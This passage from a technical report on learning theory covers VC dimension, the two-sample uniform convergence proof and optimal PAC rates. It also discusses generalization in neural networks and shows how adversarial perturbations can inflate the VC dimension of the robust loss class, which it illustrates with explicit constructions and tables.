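The middle inequality holds because ERM minimizes empirical risk, and the outer two use the small gaps, once for $\hat{h}$ and once for $h^*$.

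No learner can PAC learn a class of infinite VC dimension. Fix any learner and any sample size $m$. The class shatters some set of $2m$ points. Let all of them be equally likely, and choose their correct labels by tossing coins. Some member of the class produces each possible labeling, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees at most $m$ of the points and is wrong on each of the others with probability $1/2$, so its expected risk is at least $1/4$. At least one fixed labeling therefore gives an expected risk of at least $1/4$, and for that labeling the risk exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$. The same argument works for every $m$, so no sample size gives the PAC guarantee at $\varepsilon=1/8$ and $\delta=1/10$. The argument holds whatever predictor the learner returns, so voting would not help.

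### The proof with an imaginary second sample

It remains to show that a finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence. If $\mathcal{H}$ is finite, we can add up the failure probabilities of its members (a union bound), which gives $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For an infinite class, VC theory replaces the size of the class with its growth function (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). But the growth function counts patterns on a finite list of points, whereas the risk $R(h)$ depends on the whole distribution. The proof resolves this mismatch by introducing a hypothetical second sample.

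1. **Replace the risk by a second empirical risk.** Imagine another sample $S'$ of $m$ examples from $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose some $h$ has a gap above $\varepsilon$ between its risk and its empirical risk on $S$. We can pick this $h$ by looking at $S$ alone, so $S'$ is a fair test of it, and with probability at least $1/2$ its empirical risk on $S'$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of its risk (provided $m\varepsilon^2\ge 2$). In that case its empirical risks on $S$ and $S'$ differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The probability of a large gap between risk and empirical risk is therefore at most twice the probability that, for some $h$, the two samples disagree by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

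2. **Shuffle the two samples.** Pair the $i$-th example of $S$ with the $i$-th example of $S'$, and for each pair toss a coin to decide whether they change places. All $2m$ examples come independently from the same distribution, so the swaps change no probabilities. Now hold the $2m$ examples fixed. The only randomness left is in the $m$ coins.

3. **Count the loss patterns.** The disagreement depends on $h$ only through its losses on the $2m$ examples. With the correct labels fixed, the label that $h$ gives to the single point $x_i$ determines its loss there, so there are exactly as many loss patterns as label patterns, at most $\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(2m)$. **This is the step that perturbations break**, because the robust loss at $x_i$ depends on labels throughout $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$.

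4. **Bound the disagreement for one pattern.** Each coin decides which sample receives an error when exactly one example of the pair has one. For a fixed loss pattern the difference between the two empirical risks is an average of $m$ independent terms, each of them −1, 0 or +1 and with mean zero. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ in size by $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$.

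5. **Add up.** A union bound over the loss patterns, together with the factor 2 for introducing $S'$, gives

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}|R(h)-\hat{R}(h)|>\varepsilon\Big]\le 4\,\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(2m)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, when $d$ is finite, $\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(2m)$ grows no faster than the polynomial $(2em/d)^d$. The exponential factor shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so the bound tends to zero. When $d$ is infinite, $\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(2m)=4^m$ grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks, and the bound is useless. For $d=1$, $\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(2m)$ is at most $2m+1$, and with $\varepsilon=0.05$ the bound falls to $\delta=0.05$ at about 51,000 examples.

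Except for the count of patterns, every step of the argument works for any loss with values 0 and 1, including the robust loss. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, name two conditions that together are enough for ERM to succeed: unseen data come from the same distribution as the training data, and the class has low capacity. Perturbed test points violate the first condition. RERM removes this mismatch, so the proof lacks only a bound on the number of robust-loss patterns.

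### The optimal rates

Solving the final bound for $m$ gives a sample size of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, which is slightly too large. The optimal rates are

$$m_{\text{realizable}}\asymp\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},\qquad m_{\text{agnostic}}\asymp\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\asymp$ means that the two sides differ at most by constant factors. For $d=1$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ the formulas come to 80 and about 1,600. These figures leave out the constants, so they show how the demand grows and are not sample sizes to rely on.

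The power of $\varepsilon$ differs because the learner needs different evidence in the two settings. In the realizable setting, one error is enough to discard a classifier, so the sample only has to hit the error region of every classifier whose error rate is at least $\varepsilon$. This takes about $1/\varepsilon$ examples. In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier in the class can make errors, so the learner has to distinguish two error rates that differ by $\varepsilon$. This is like deciding which way a nearly fair coin leans, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that for every $d$, some class of VC dimension $d$ requires the full agnostic rate even when the labels are not random but determined by a fixed function outside the class.

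For the realizable setting, Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, lists two lower bounds from 1989. Every learner needs at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\}$$

examples when $\varepsilon\le 1/8$ and $\delta\le 1/100$, and the part with $\ln(1/\delta)$ holds for all $\varepsilon<1/2$ and all $\delta$. That part comes from a distribution with one common point and one rare point of probability just above $\varepsilon$. If the sample misses the rare point, the learner has to guess its label. For the part with $d$, put most of the probability on one point of a shattered set and spread $8\varepsilon$ evenly over the other $d-1$. A sample of $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples then contains on average only $(d-1)/4$ draws of rare points, and the learner must guess on all the rest.

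The upper and lower bounds on the number of examples can be close. For cut-offs at $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, every learner needs at least 57 examples, and the two-stretches argument from the beginning shows that 74 are enough.

The general upper bound took much longer to find. For ERM, the two-sample proof can be adapted to the realizable case. A classifier with risk above $\varepsilon$ and no errors on $S$ will usually make at least $\varepsilon m/2$ errors on $S'$. The coin tosses put all of these errors in $S'$ with probability at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$, so the total failure probability is at most $2\,\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(2m)\,2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. Making this bound at most $\delta$ requires 625 examples for $d=1$ and the usual $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In general, it requires a sample size of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, a result that Hanneke credits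 to Vapnik in 1982 and to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth in 1989.

In the agnostic setting, the extra logarithm was an artefact of the proof. Ben-David and colleagues credit the proof that ERM attains the optimal rate to Talagrand's 1994 chaining technique, which replaces the single union bound with a series of finer and finer ones. In the realizable setting, for some classes every proper learner needs the logarithm, according to a proof cited in Larsen's *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022). Hans Simon came close to removing it in 2015 with a majority vote of classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. Hanneke removed it altogether, in a result published in 2016, with a vote of about $m^{0.79}$ classifiers trained on heavily overlapping subsamples. Larsen showed that bagging, a much older method that takes a vote of classifiers trained on random resamples of the data,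 reaches the same rate with a number of resamples that grows only like $\ln(m/\delta)$.

Letting the learner output a predictor outside the class therefore helps even without an adversary, but only slightly, since the factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 3 at $\varepsilon=0.05$. These rates are also lower bounds for robust learning, because robust learning is the ordinary problem when the adversary cannot move any point. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare their robust bounds with these rates.

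### What a worst-case guarantee leaves open

These results all concern the worst-case distribution. The sine classifiers have infinite VC dimension, so at any sample size, every learner fails on some distribution. But if only ten readings occur, a learner can memorise their labels, whatever the class. A guarantee that covers all distributions at once requires a finite VC dimension, but a learner can do well on a particular distribution without one. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same distinction in discussing neural networks, where it has become important.

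A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,x)$. For a fixed architecture, each setting of the weights gives one classifier, and these classifiers form the hypothesis class. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determined how large the VC dimension of a ReLU network can be for a given number of weights $W$ and layers $L$. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, did the same for Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. They analysed a simplified version with "hard attention", in which each position takes input only from the highest-scoring earlier positions instead of from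 a weighted mixture.

| Architecture | Largest VC dimension, up to constants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold units (output jumps between fixed values) | $W\log W$ | earlier work, in Bartlett and colleagues |
| ReLU units | between $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$ | Bartlett and colleagues |
| Hard-attention Transformer, input length $T$ | between $WL\log(TW/L)$ and $WL\log(TW)$ | Yang and colleagues |

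In the last two rows, the VC dimension can exceed the number of weights by a factor that grows with depth. The construction behind the lower bound for ReLU networks stores many labels in the binary digits of one weight, as the sine classifiers do, and later layers extract the digit that corresponds to the input. Finite precision limits the VC dimension here too, to at most $32W$ with 32-bit weights.

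Even if a network's VC dimension were only equal to its number of weights, $W$, the sample bounds would require too many examples to be useful in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) estimates that a gap of 0.05 requires roughly 3,200 examples per unit of VC dimension. By that estimate, a network with 10,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, would need about 32 million labeled examples.

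The bounds might be loose, or training might only reach a small and simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. Then they trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The table shows accuracy in percent, with all explicit measures against overfitting switched off.

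| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

The networks memorised labels that had nothing to do with the images, and on new images they did no better than guessing among ten categories. Training took longer than on the true labels only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. With two common countermeasures against overfitting switched on, it still fitted 91.2%. (AlexNet on CIFAR10 was an exception: with one of these measures, weight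 decay, it failed to fit the random labels.)

Fitting one random labeling is strong evidence of a large VC dimension, although shattering the images would require fitting every labeling. If the class in a two-category version of the experiment had a VC dimension of at most 12,500, then by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it could produce at most a fraction $e^{-6250}$ of all labelings of 50,000 images, and a random labeling would practically never be among them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+k$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct points with $k$ coordinates. The construction projects the points onto a line and places one kink just before each point, so the output weights can be found one at a time. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size they used, 102,352 weights are enough.

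The experiment also shows why a sharper constant would not make the VC bound useful here. The bound depends on $m$, $d$ and $\delta$ but not on the labels, so it is the same for the true and the random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 0.90 between training and test error, so a valid bound must be at least that large. Such a bound gives no useful information about the true labels, where the gap is 0.14.

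Recent work treats the guarantee from a finite VC dimension as settled and disagrees mainly about what to use for large neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes VC bounds for networks with more weights than examples as often vacuous, meaning that they allow an error of 100%, and turns to bounds that use the data and the trained network. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) goes further, citing a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter as proof that in deep learning every uniform bound over a set of networks fixed before seeing the data must be vacuous, because such sets contain networks that memorise noise. This claim looks too broad, since the reason applies only to sets that do contain such networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that large networks don't contradict the VC theorem, because they don't meet its condition. They are sceptical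 of the popular alternative, which is that networks perform well because the training method favours simple individual networks, since no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with low risk. Yang and colleagues still regard the VC dimension as the natural baseline for a class with unrestricted weights.

None of these objections applies to a class of VC dimension 1, for which the bounds are small and ERM needs few examples on any distribution. But VC dimension measures the class as a whole, not its individual members. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a class of low capacity can consist entirely of very complicated classifiers, and that the ordinary guarantees hold for it unchanged. For example, ERM needs the same number of examples to learn the shuffled cut-offs as it does to learn the cut-offs in their original order.

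## How perturbations make a class of VC dimension 1 behave like a large one

The proof with two samples fails in the robust setting only because the number of label patterns no longer limits the number of loss patterns. We can avoid that step by measuring the richness of the losses directly. For each classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$, the robust loss is a function that takes a labeled example and returns 0 or 1. Montasser and colleagues collect these functions in the robust loss class,

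$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}^{\mathcal{U}} = \big\{\,\ell_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\,\cdot\,) \;:\; h\in\mathcal{H}\,\big\},$$

where the dot stands for the labeled example.

Functions in the robust loss class take two values, so shattering and VC dimension are defined as they are for classifiers, but with labeled examples as the points. The class shatters $n$ labeled examples if, for each of the $2^n$ ways to divide them into a first and a second group, some $h\in\mathcal{H}$ is robustly right on every example in the first group and robustly wrong on every example in the second.

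If the adversary cannot move any point, the robust loss class has the same VC dimension as $\mathcal{H}$, because the loss patterns are just the label patterns with some signs flipped. For the cut-offs, the robust loss class also has VC dimension 1, whatever the radius $\gamma$. The classifier $h_a$ makes a robust error on a positive reading $x$ when $a > x-\gamma$, and on a negative reading when $a\le x+\gamma$. If $h_a$ is wrong on the higher of two positive readings, it is therefore also wrong on the lower one. If it is wrong on the lower of two negative readings, it is also wrong on the higher one. For one positive and one negative reading, if some cut-off is right on both, then no cut-off is wrong on both. So no pair of examples can have all four patterns of right and wrong.

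*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines the same quantity differently and names it the adversarial VC dimension. It replaces each classifier with a "corrupted" version that outputs a third value, ⊥, at every point whose perturbation set contains points with different predicted labels. An output of ⊥ counts as wrong whatever the correct label. With a radius of 0.5, the corrupted version of the cut-off at 5 gives −1 below 4.5, ⊥ from 4.5 up to 5.5, and +1 from 5.5 onward. The ordinary loss of the corrupted classifier equals the robust loss of the original one, so the two definitions agree.

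This translation doesn't turn robust learning into ordinary learning. An ordinary learner with three outputs could give −1 at 4.9 and +1 at 5.1, but no real classifier has a corrupted version that does this, because the perturbation sets of those two readings overlap. Montasser and colleagues note that robust learning cannot, in general, be phrased as ordinary learning with a modified class or loss.

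### What the dimension of the loss class controls

The two-sample proof now gives uniform convergence of the robust risk, with the growth function of the robust loss class in place of $\tau_{\mathcal{H}}$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds that growth function if the robust loss class has finite VC dimension. According to Montasser's dissertation, a sufficient sample size is

$$n = C\cdot\frac{d_{\mathcal{U}}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

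where $d_{\mathcal{U}}$ is the VC dimension of the robust loss class and $C$ is a constant. This is the ordinary agnostic rate with $d_{\mathcal{U}}$ in place of $d$. With that many examples RERM learns the class robustly. The bound of Cullina and colleagues has an additional logarithmic factor, which they note a chaining argument can improve.

Conversely, uniform convergence fails if the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension. For any sample size $n$, the class then shatters some set of $2n$ labeled examples. Let all of them be equally likely. The sample contains at most $n$ of them, and some $h$ has robust loss 0 on exactly those and 1 on all the others. Its empirical robust risk is 0, but its robust risk is at least $1/2$. So uniform convergence holds if and only if the robust loss class has finite VC dimension. Without perturbations, this dimension equals $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$,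 but with perturbations the two can differ greatly.

### Four classifiers and two readings

The construction of Montasser and colleagues is easiest to follow with two points, such as the readings 3 and 7 with a radius of 0.5. The adversary can replace 3 with anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and 7 with anything from 6.5 to 7.5, so the two perturbation sets do not overlap.

We want one classifier for each pattern of robust errors on the two readings, so we index the classifiers by two bits, where a 1 means a robust error on that reading. For each bit equal to 1, the classifier outputs −1 at one point in the corresponding perturbation set. It outputs +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a point labeled −1, because each uses its own offset: 0.1 for $h_{10}$, 0.2 for $h_{01}$ and 0.3 for $h_{11}$. A classifier's signature is the set of points it labels −1, which is {3.1} for $h_{10}$, {7.2} for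 $h_{01}$, {3.3, 7.3} for $h_{11}$ and empty for $h_{00}$.

| Classifier | 3 | 7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $h_{10}$ | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $h_{01}$ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| $h_{11}$ | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

At every other point of the line all four give +1.

To find the VC dimension, we check pairs of points. If a pair includes 3, 7 or any point outside the table, that point always gets +1, and the pair lacks both patterns with −1 there. This leaves the six pairs of signature points:

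| Pair | (+1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 3.3 | $h_{00}, h_{01}$ | $h_{10}$ | $h_{11}$ | none |
| 3.1 and 7.2 | $h_{00}, h_{11}$ | $h_{10}$ | $h_{01}$ | none |
| 3.1 and 7.3 | $h_{00}, h_{01}$ | $h_{10}$ | $h_{11}$ | none |
| 3.3 and 7.2 | $h_{00}, h_{10}$ | $h_{11}$ | $h_{01}$ | none |
| 7.2 and 7.3 | $h_{00}, h_{10}$ | $h_{01}$ | $h_{11}$ | none |
| 3.3 and 7.3 | $h_{00}, h_{10}, h_{01}$ | none | none | $h_{11}$ |

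The class shatters no pair, but it does shatter single points such as 3.1, so its VC dimension is 1.

If both readings have the correct label +1, the classifier $h_{10}$ is wrong at 3.1, which the adversary can reach from 3, and right everywhere between 6.5 and 7.5. Its robust loss is therefore 1 at the first reading and 0 at the second.

| Classifier | Robust loss at (3, +1) | Robust loss at (7, +1) |
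|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $h_{10}$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_{01}$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_{11}$ | 1 | 1 |

All four patterns occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples and has VC dimension 2. It can't be higher, because four classifiers have at most four loss functions.

The example works only because the classifiers use fresh points. Suppose they all shared the offset 0.1, so that $h_{11}$ gave −1 at 3.1 and 7.1, $h_{10}$ at 3.1 only and $h_{01}$ at 7.1 only. The robust losses would be the same as before, but the class would shatter the pair 3.1 and 7.1, so its VC dimension would also be 2. With separate points, $h_{10}$ and $h_{11}$ still both fail near 3, but they fail at different points, so this overlap no longer contributes to shattering.

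### Any number of points

For $m$ points, Montasser and colleagues choose $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with disjoint perturbation sets and build one classifier $h_b$ for every string $b$ of $m$ bits. They go through the strings one at a time. For each $i$ with $b_i=1$, they pick a point in $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$ that is not one of the centres $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and that no earlier classifier has used. These points form the signature $Z_b$, and

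$$h_b(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x\in Z_b\\ +1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the number line with radius 0.5 we can write the points down explicitly. Place the centres at $2,4,\dots,2m$, read $b$ as a binary number $N(b)$ between 0 and $2^m-1$, and let $h_b$ mark the point

$$2i+\frac{N(b)}{2^{m+1}}\quad\text{for every } i \text{ with } b_i=1.$$

The offset is less than 0.5, so the mark lies within the adversary's reach, and different strings have different offsets, so no two classifiers share a mark. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, by the three cases for classes with disjoint marked sets. The robust loss is

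$$\ell_{\mathcal{U}}\big(h_b;(x_i,+1)\big) = b_i,$$

because $h_b$ has a mark in $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$ exactly when $b_i=1$. (The perturbation sets are disjoint, so a mark meant for one centre never causes an error at another.) Every string $b$ belongs to some classifier, so the robust loss class shatters the $m$ examples $(x_1,+1),\dots,(x_m,+1)$ and its VC dimension is at least $m$. With only $2^m$ classifiers, it is exactly $m$.

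For $m=10$ there are 1,024 classifiers. They all label the ten centres +1, and on any ten points of the line they produce at most 11 label patterns. But they produce 1,024 patterns of robust loss on the ten centres. Since $m$ was arbitrary, no function of $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$ alone can bound the VC dimension of the robust loss class.

RERM can fail on this class. Suppose $m=20$, the 20 centres are equally likely and all have label +1, and the sample contains ten examples. At least half of the centres are missing from the sample, and one of the classifiers has robust errors on exactly those centres. RERM may return this classifier because it has no robust errors on the sample, but its robust risk is at least 0.5. However, the class also contains $h_{00\cdots0}$, which gives +1 everywhere, so a learner that always returns this classifier has a robust risk of 0 here. A large robust loss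 class removes the guarantee of uniform convergence, but it does not by itself show that every learner restricted to classifiers in the class fails.

We can also place the constructions for $m=1,2,3,\dots$ side by side on the line, keeping all centres at least 2 apart. No two classifiers in the combined class share a mark, so its VC dimension is still 1, but its robust loss class shatters sets of every size. Therefore, no sample size guarantees uniform convergence of the robust risk for this class.

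### How isolated marks combine

The columns in the table of the four classifiers show why this happens. Each signature column contains exactly one −1. Shattering two points requires their columns to show all four patterns of labels, which takes at least two −1s in each column, so no two signature columns can do it. The robust loss at a centre combines all the columns in its perturbation set with a logical "or", because one −1 anywhere in the set is enough for an error. Combining the columns for 3.1 and 3.3 gives errors for $h_{10}$ and $h_{11}$, the classifiers whose first index bit is 1. The columns for 7.2 and 7.3 do the same for the second bit. In general, we can make any column of errors by combining columns that have a single −1 each.

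Labels that change wildly from point to point are not enough to cause this. The shuffled cut-offs change labels as wildly as any class in this report, yet their robust loss class has VC dimension 1 for every perturbation map. This is because the regions where they give +1 are nested, growing as the cut-off falls. A larger region can only remove robust errors on positive examples and can only add them on negative ones. The argument for the ordinary cut-offs used only this nesting, so it applies here too. In the construction with signatures, the regions are not nested, since each classifier fails at points where all the others are right.

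### When the adversary has finitely many choices

Half of all strings have $b_i=1$, so the construction needs $2^{m-1}$ signature points in each perturbation set and $m2^{m-1}$ in total. An interval can contain any number of points, but if every perturbation set has at most $k$ points, the VC dimension of the robust loss class exceeds $d$ by at most a factor of order $\log k$. The proof in Montasser's dissertation counts label patterns on the longer list of all the points' perturbations.

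1. Take $n$ labeled examples and write down every point that the adversary can reach from any of them. The list has at most $nk$ points.
2. The labels that $h$ gives to the listed points determine its robust loss on all $n$ examples. The number of robust loss patterns is therefore at most the number of label patterns on $nk$ points.
3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the number of label patterns is at most $(enk/d)^d$ once the list is longer than $d+1$ points.
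4. If the robust loss class shatters the $n$ examples, it produces $2^n$ patterns on them, so

$$2^n\le\left(\frac{enk}{d}\right)^d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\le d\,\log_2\frac{enk}{d}.$$

The unknown $n$ appears on both sides, but only inside a logarithm on the right. Solving the inequality gives $n\le 2d\log_2 k+3.1\,d$, so

$$\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}^{\mathcal{U}})=O(d\log k)\qquad\text{for } k\ge 2.$$

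For $d=1$, the sharper form of the lemma gives $2^n\le 1+nk$. To compare this bound with the construction, we delete from the perturbation sets every point the construction does not use. Each set then consists of the centre and $2^{m-1}$ signature points, so $k=2^{m-1}+1$.

| Signature points per set | $k$ | VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ | VC dimension of the robust loss class | Upper bound from $2^n\le1+nk$ |
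|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | 17 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 512 | 513 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 524,288 | 524,289 | 1 | 20 | 23 |

The construction comes close to the upper bound throughout, so the factor $\log k$ is not an artefact of the proof. The same holds for larger $d$, which we can show by placing $d$ copies of the construction side by side and letting a classifier choose its behaviour in each copy independently. The VC dimensions add up, so the class has VC dimension $d$ and the robust loss class has VC dimension $dm$, while $k$ stays the same.

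The main sample size bound that Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour prove in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) grows roughly in proportion to $kd$, apart from logarithms. They model the learner and the adversary as players in a zero-sum game, and their learner returns a combination of classifiers. Montasser and colleagues pointed out that the analysis behind an earlier version of that bound would also cover RERM, and that the combination served only to make the computation feasible. They did not know whether a learner confined to the class could replace the factor of $k$ with a power of $\log k$. The $O(d\log k)$ bound shows that it can, because RERM learns whenever uniform convergence holds. Montasser credits this bound to Attias and colleagues, and *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves it by the same counting argument. In the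 realizable setting, a single run of RERM needs about $d\log(k)/\varepsilon$ examples, up to further logarithms, according to Montasser's paper on bagging.

Digital images have finite perturbation sets, but these sets can be very large. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the adversary may change each of them by up to 8 steps in either direction, it has up to $k = 17^{3072}$ choices, and $\log_2 k$ is about 12,600. Even for a class of VC dimension 1, the counting argument allows the robust loss class to have a VC dimension in the thousands. Any better bound has to use the shape of the classifiers and the perturbation sets.

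### Half-spaces do not get harder

A half-space is the counterpart of a half-plane for points with $q$ coordinates. It gives +1 where $a\cdot x-b>0$ and −1 where $a\cdot x-b<0$, for some vector $a$ and number $b$. The class has VC dimension $q+1$. A ball contains infinitely many points, so the bound with $\log k$ does not apply to it, but Cullina and colleagues computed the VC dimension of the robust loss class exactly. Their adversary may add to $x$ any vector from a fixed set $B$ that is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. The result is

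$$\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}^{\mathcal{U}})=q+1-\dim V_B,$$

where $V_B$ is the largest linear subspace inside $B$. The balls of the usual norms are bounded, so they contain no line, $\dim V_B$ is 0, and the dimension stays at $q+1$.

For a bounded ball the upper bound has a short proof. The most that the adversary can change $a\cdot x$ is $\max_{z\in B}a\cdot z$, a number that depends on $a$ but not on $x$. We can rescale $a$ and $b$ so that it equals 1. Then the half-space is robustly right on $(x_i,y_i)$ exactly when

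$$v_i = y_i\,(a\cdot x_i-b) > 1.$$

(Like Cullina and colleagues, we count a point on the boundary as an error.) For fixed examples, the list $(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ depends linearly on the $q+1$ numbers in $a$ and $b$, so these lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most $q+1$. If $n>q+1$, there are numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$, not all zero, with $\sum_i w_iv_i=0$ for every half-space. We can flip all their signs if necessary to make $\sum_i w_i\ge0$, so at least one $w_i$ is positive.

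Suppose some half-space were robustly right exactly on the examples with $w_i>0$. Then $v_i-1$ would be positive where $w_i$ is positive, and zero or negative where $w_i$ is negative, so $\sum_i w_i(v_i-1)$ would be positive. But this sum equals $0-\sum_i w_i$, which is at most zero. So no half-space produces that pattern, and the robust loss class shatters no set of more than $q+1$ examples.

Placing the points far apart is enough for the lower bound. The eight half-planes that shattered the triangle $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ all have boundaries at least 1 away from its corners. An adversary with radius 0.5 therefore can't change the label at any corner, and the robust losses take all eight patterns. For a larger radius, we enlarge the triangle.

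The dimension falls when $B$ contains a whole line. Suppose the points are pairs $(u,v)$ and the adversary may change $v$ by any amount. Every half-plane with a slanted or horizontal boundary is then robustly wrong everywhere. Only vertical boundaries remain useful, and they act as thresholds on $u$ with either side labelled positive. The formula gives $2+1-1=2$, one less than the ordinary VC dimension of half-planes.

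This result concerns the number of examples a learner needs, not the accuracy it can reach. A stronger adversary still raises the lowest robust risk in the class, as it did for the cut-off at 5. The result is also compatible with the work of Schmidt and colleagues, who described mixtures of two Gaussian distributions in $q$ dimensions for which ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples and robust learning takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{q}/\log q$. The worst-case guarantee for half-spaces already requires a number of examples proportional to $q$, with or without an adversary. Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples for those mixtures than in the worst case, and perturbations remove part of that advantage.

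Half-spaces and the counterexample also differ in the points whose perturbation sets cross a classifier's boundary. If the adversary can leave $x$ unchanged, a robust error at $x$ is either an ordinary error or such a crossing. The crossing points form a region for each classifier, and *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls the collection of these regions the margin class. For a half-space and a norm ball, the region is a strip along the boundary, and the class of these strips has finite VC dimension. In the construction with signatures, the region of $h_b$ contains exactly those centres $x_i$ with $b_i=1$. The regions therefore shatter all $m$ centres, even though the classifiers shatter no pair of points.

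### An increase with one mark per classifier

According to Montasser's dissertation, Cullina and colleagues also gave the first example in which the dimension rises. The dissertation describes the construction with signatures as independent. In the example by Cullina and colleagues, the points have $q$ whole-number coordinates. Each classifier labels one point +1 and all others −1, so the class has VC dimension 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. In the plane, a classifier makes a robust error on $(-1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, both with true label −1, if the adversary can move that point to the one the classifier labels +1.

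| Marked point | Robust loss at $(-1,1)$ | Robust loss at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,0)$ | 1 | 1 |

For general $q$, the $i$-th example has −1 in coordinate $i$ and 1 in all the others. A mark with all coordinates 0 or 1 is within reach of the $i$-th example exactly when its $i$-th coordinate is 0. The $2^q$ such marks therefore produce all patterns of robust loss on the $q$ examples, so the robust loss class has VC dimension at least $q$. Each perturbation set contains $3^q$ grid points, so $\log_2 k$ is about $1.6q$. This example also attains the factor $\log k$ up to a constant, and its perturbation sets are simple boxes.

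Here a single mark can cause several robust errors because the perturbation sets overlap. A classifier with one mark errs on exactly the examples inside a box around that mark. Boxes in $q$ dimensions have VC dimension $2q$ (4 for rectangles in the plane), so the robust loss class has VC dimension at most $2q$, which is 2 on a line. The construction with signatures exceeds any fixed limit, even on a line, because each of its classifiers may have marks near many different centres.

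## Why no learner confined to the class can succeed

A learner can sometimes succeed without uniform convergence. The combined class from the end of the construction with signatures still contains the classifier $h_0$ that gives +1 everywhere. This classifier makes no robust error on examples with label +1. Every classifier in the class makes a robust error on every example with label −1, because the adversary can choose any point in an interval and each classifier gives −1 at only finitely many points. So no member of the class has a lower robust loss than $h_0$, and a learner that ignores its sample and returns $h_0$ is optimal for every distribution.

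In ordinary learning, a class without uniform convergence has no successful learner of any kind. Montasser and colleagues point out that robust learning belongs to a wider family of problems, which Vapnik called general learning, where uniform convergence is sufficient but not always necessary. A proof that every proper learner fails therefore also requires that the class not contain $h_0$ or any other classifier that is safe on nearly all the centres.

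### Three readings, three classifiers, one example

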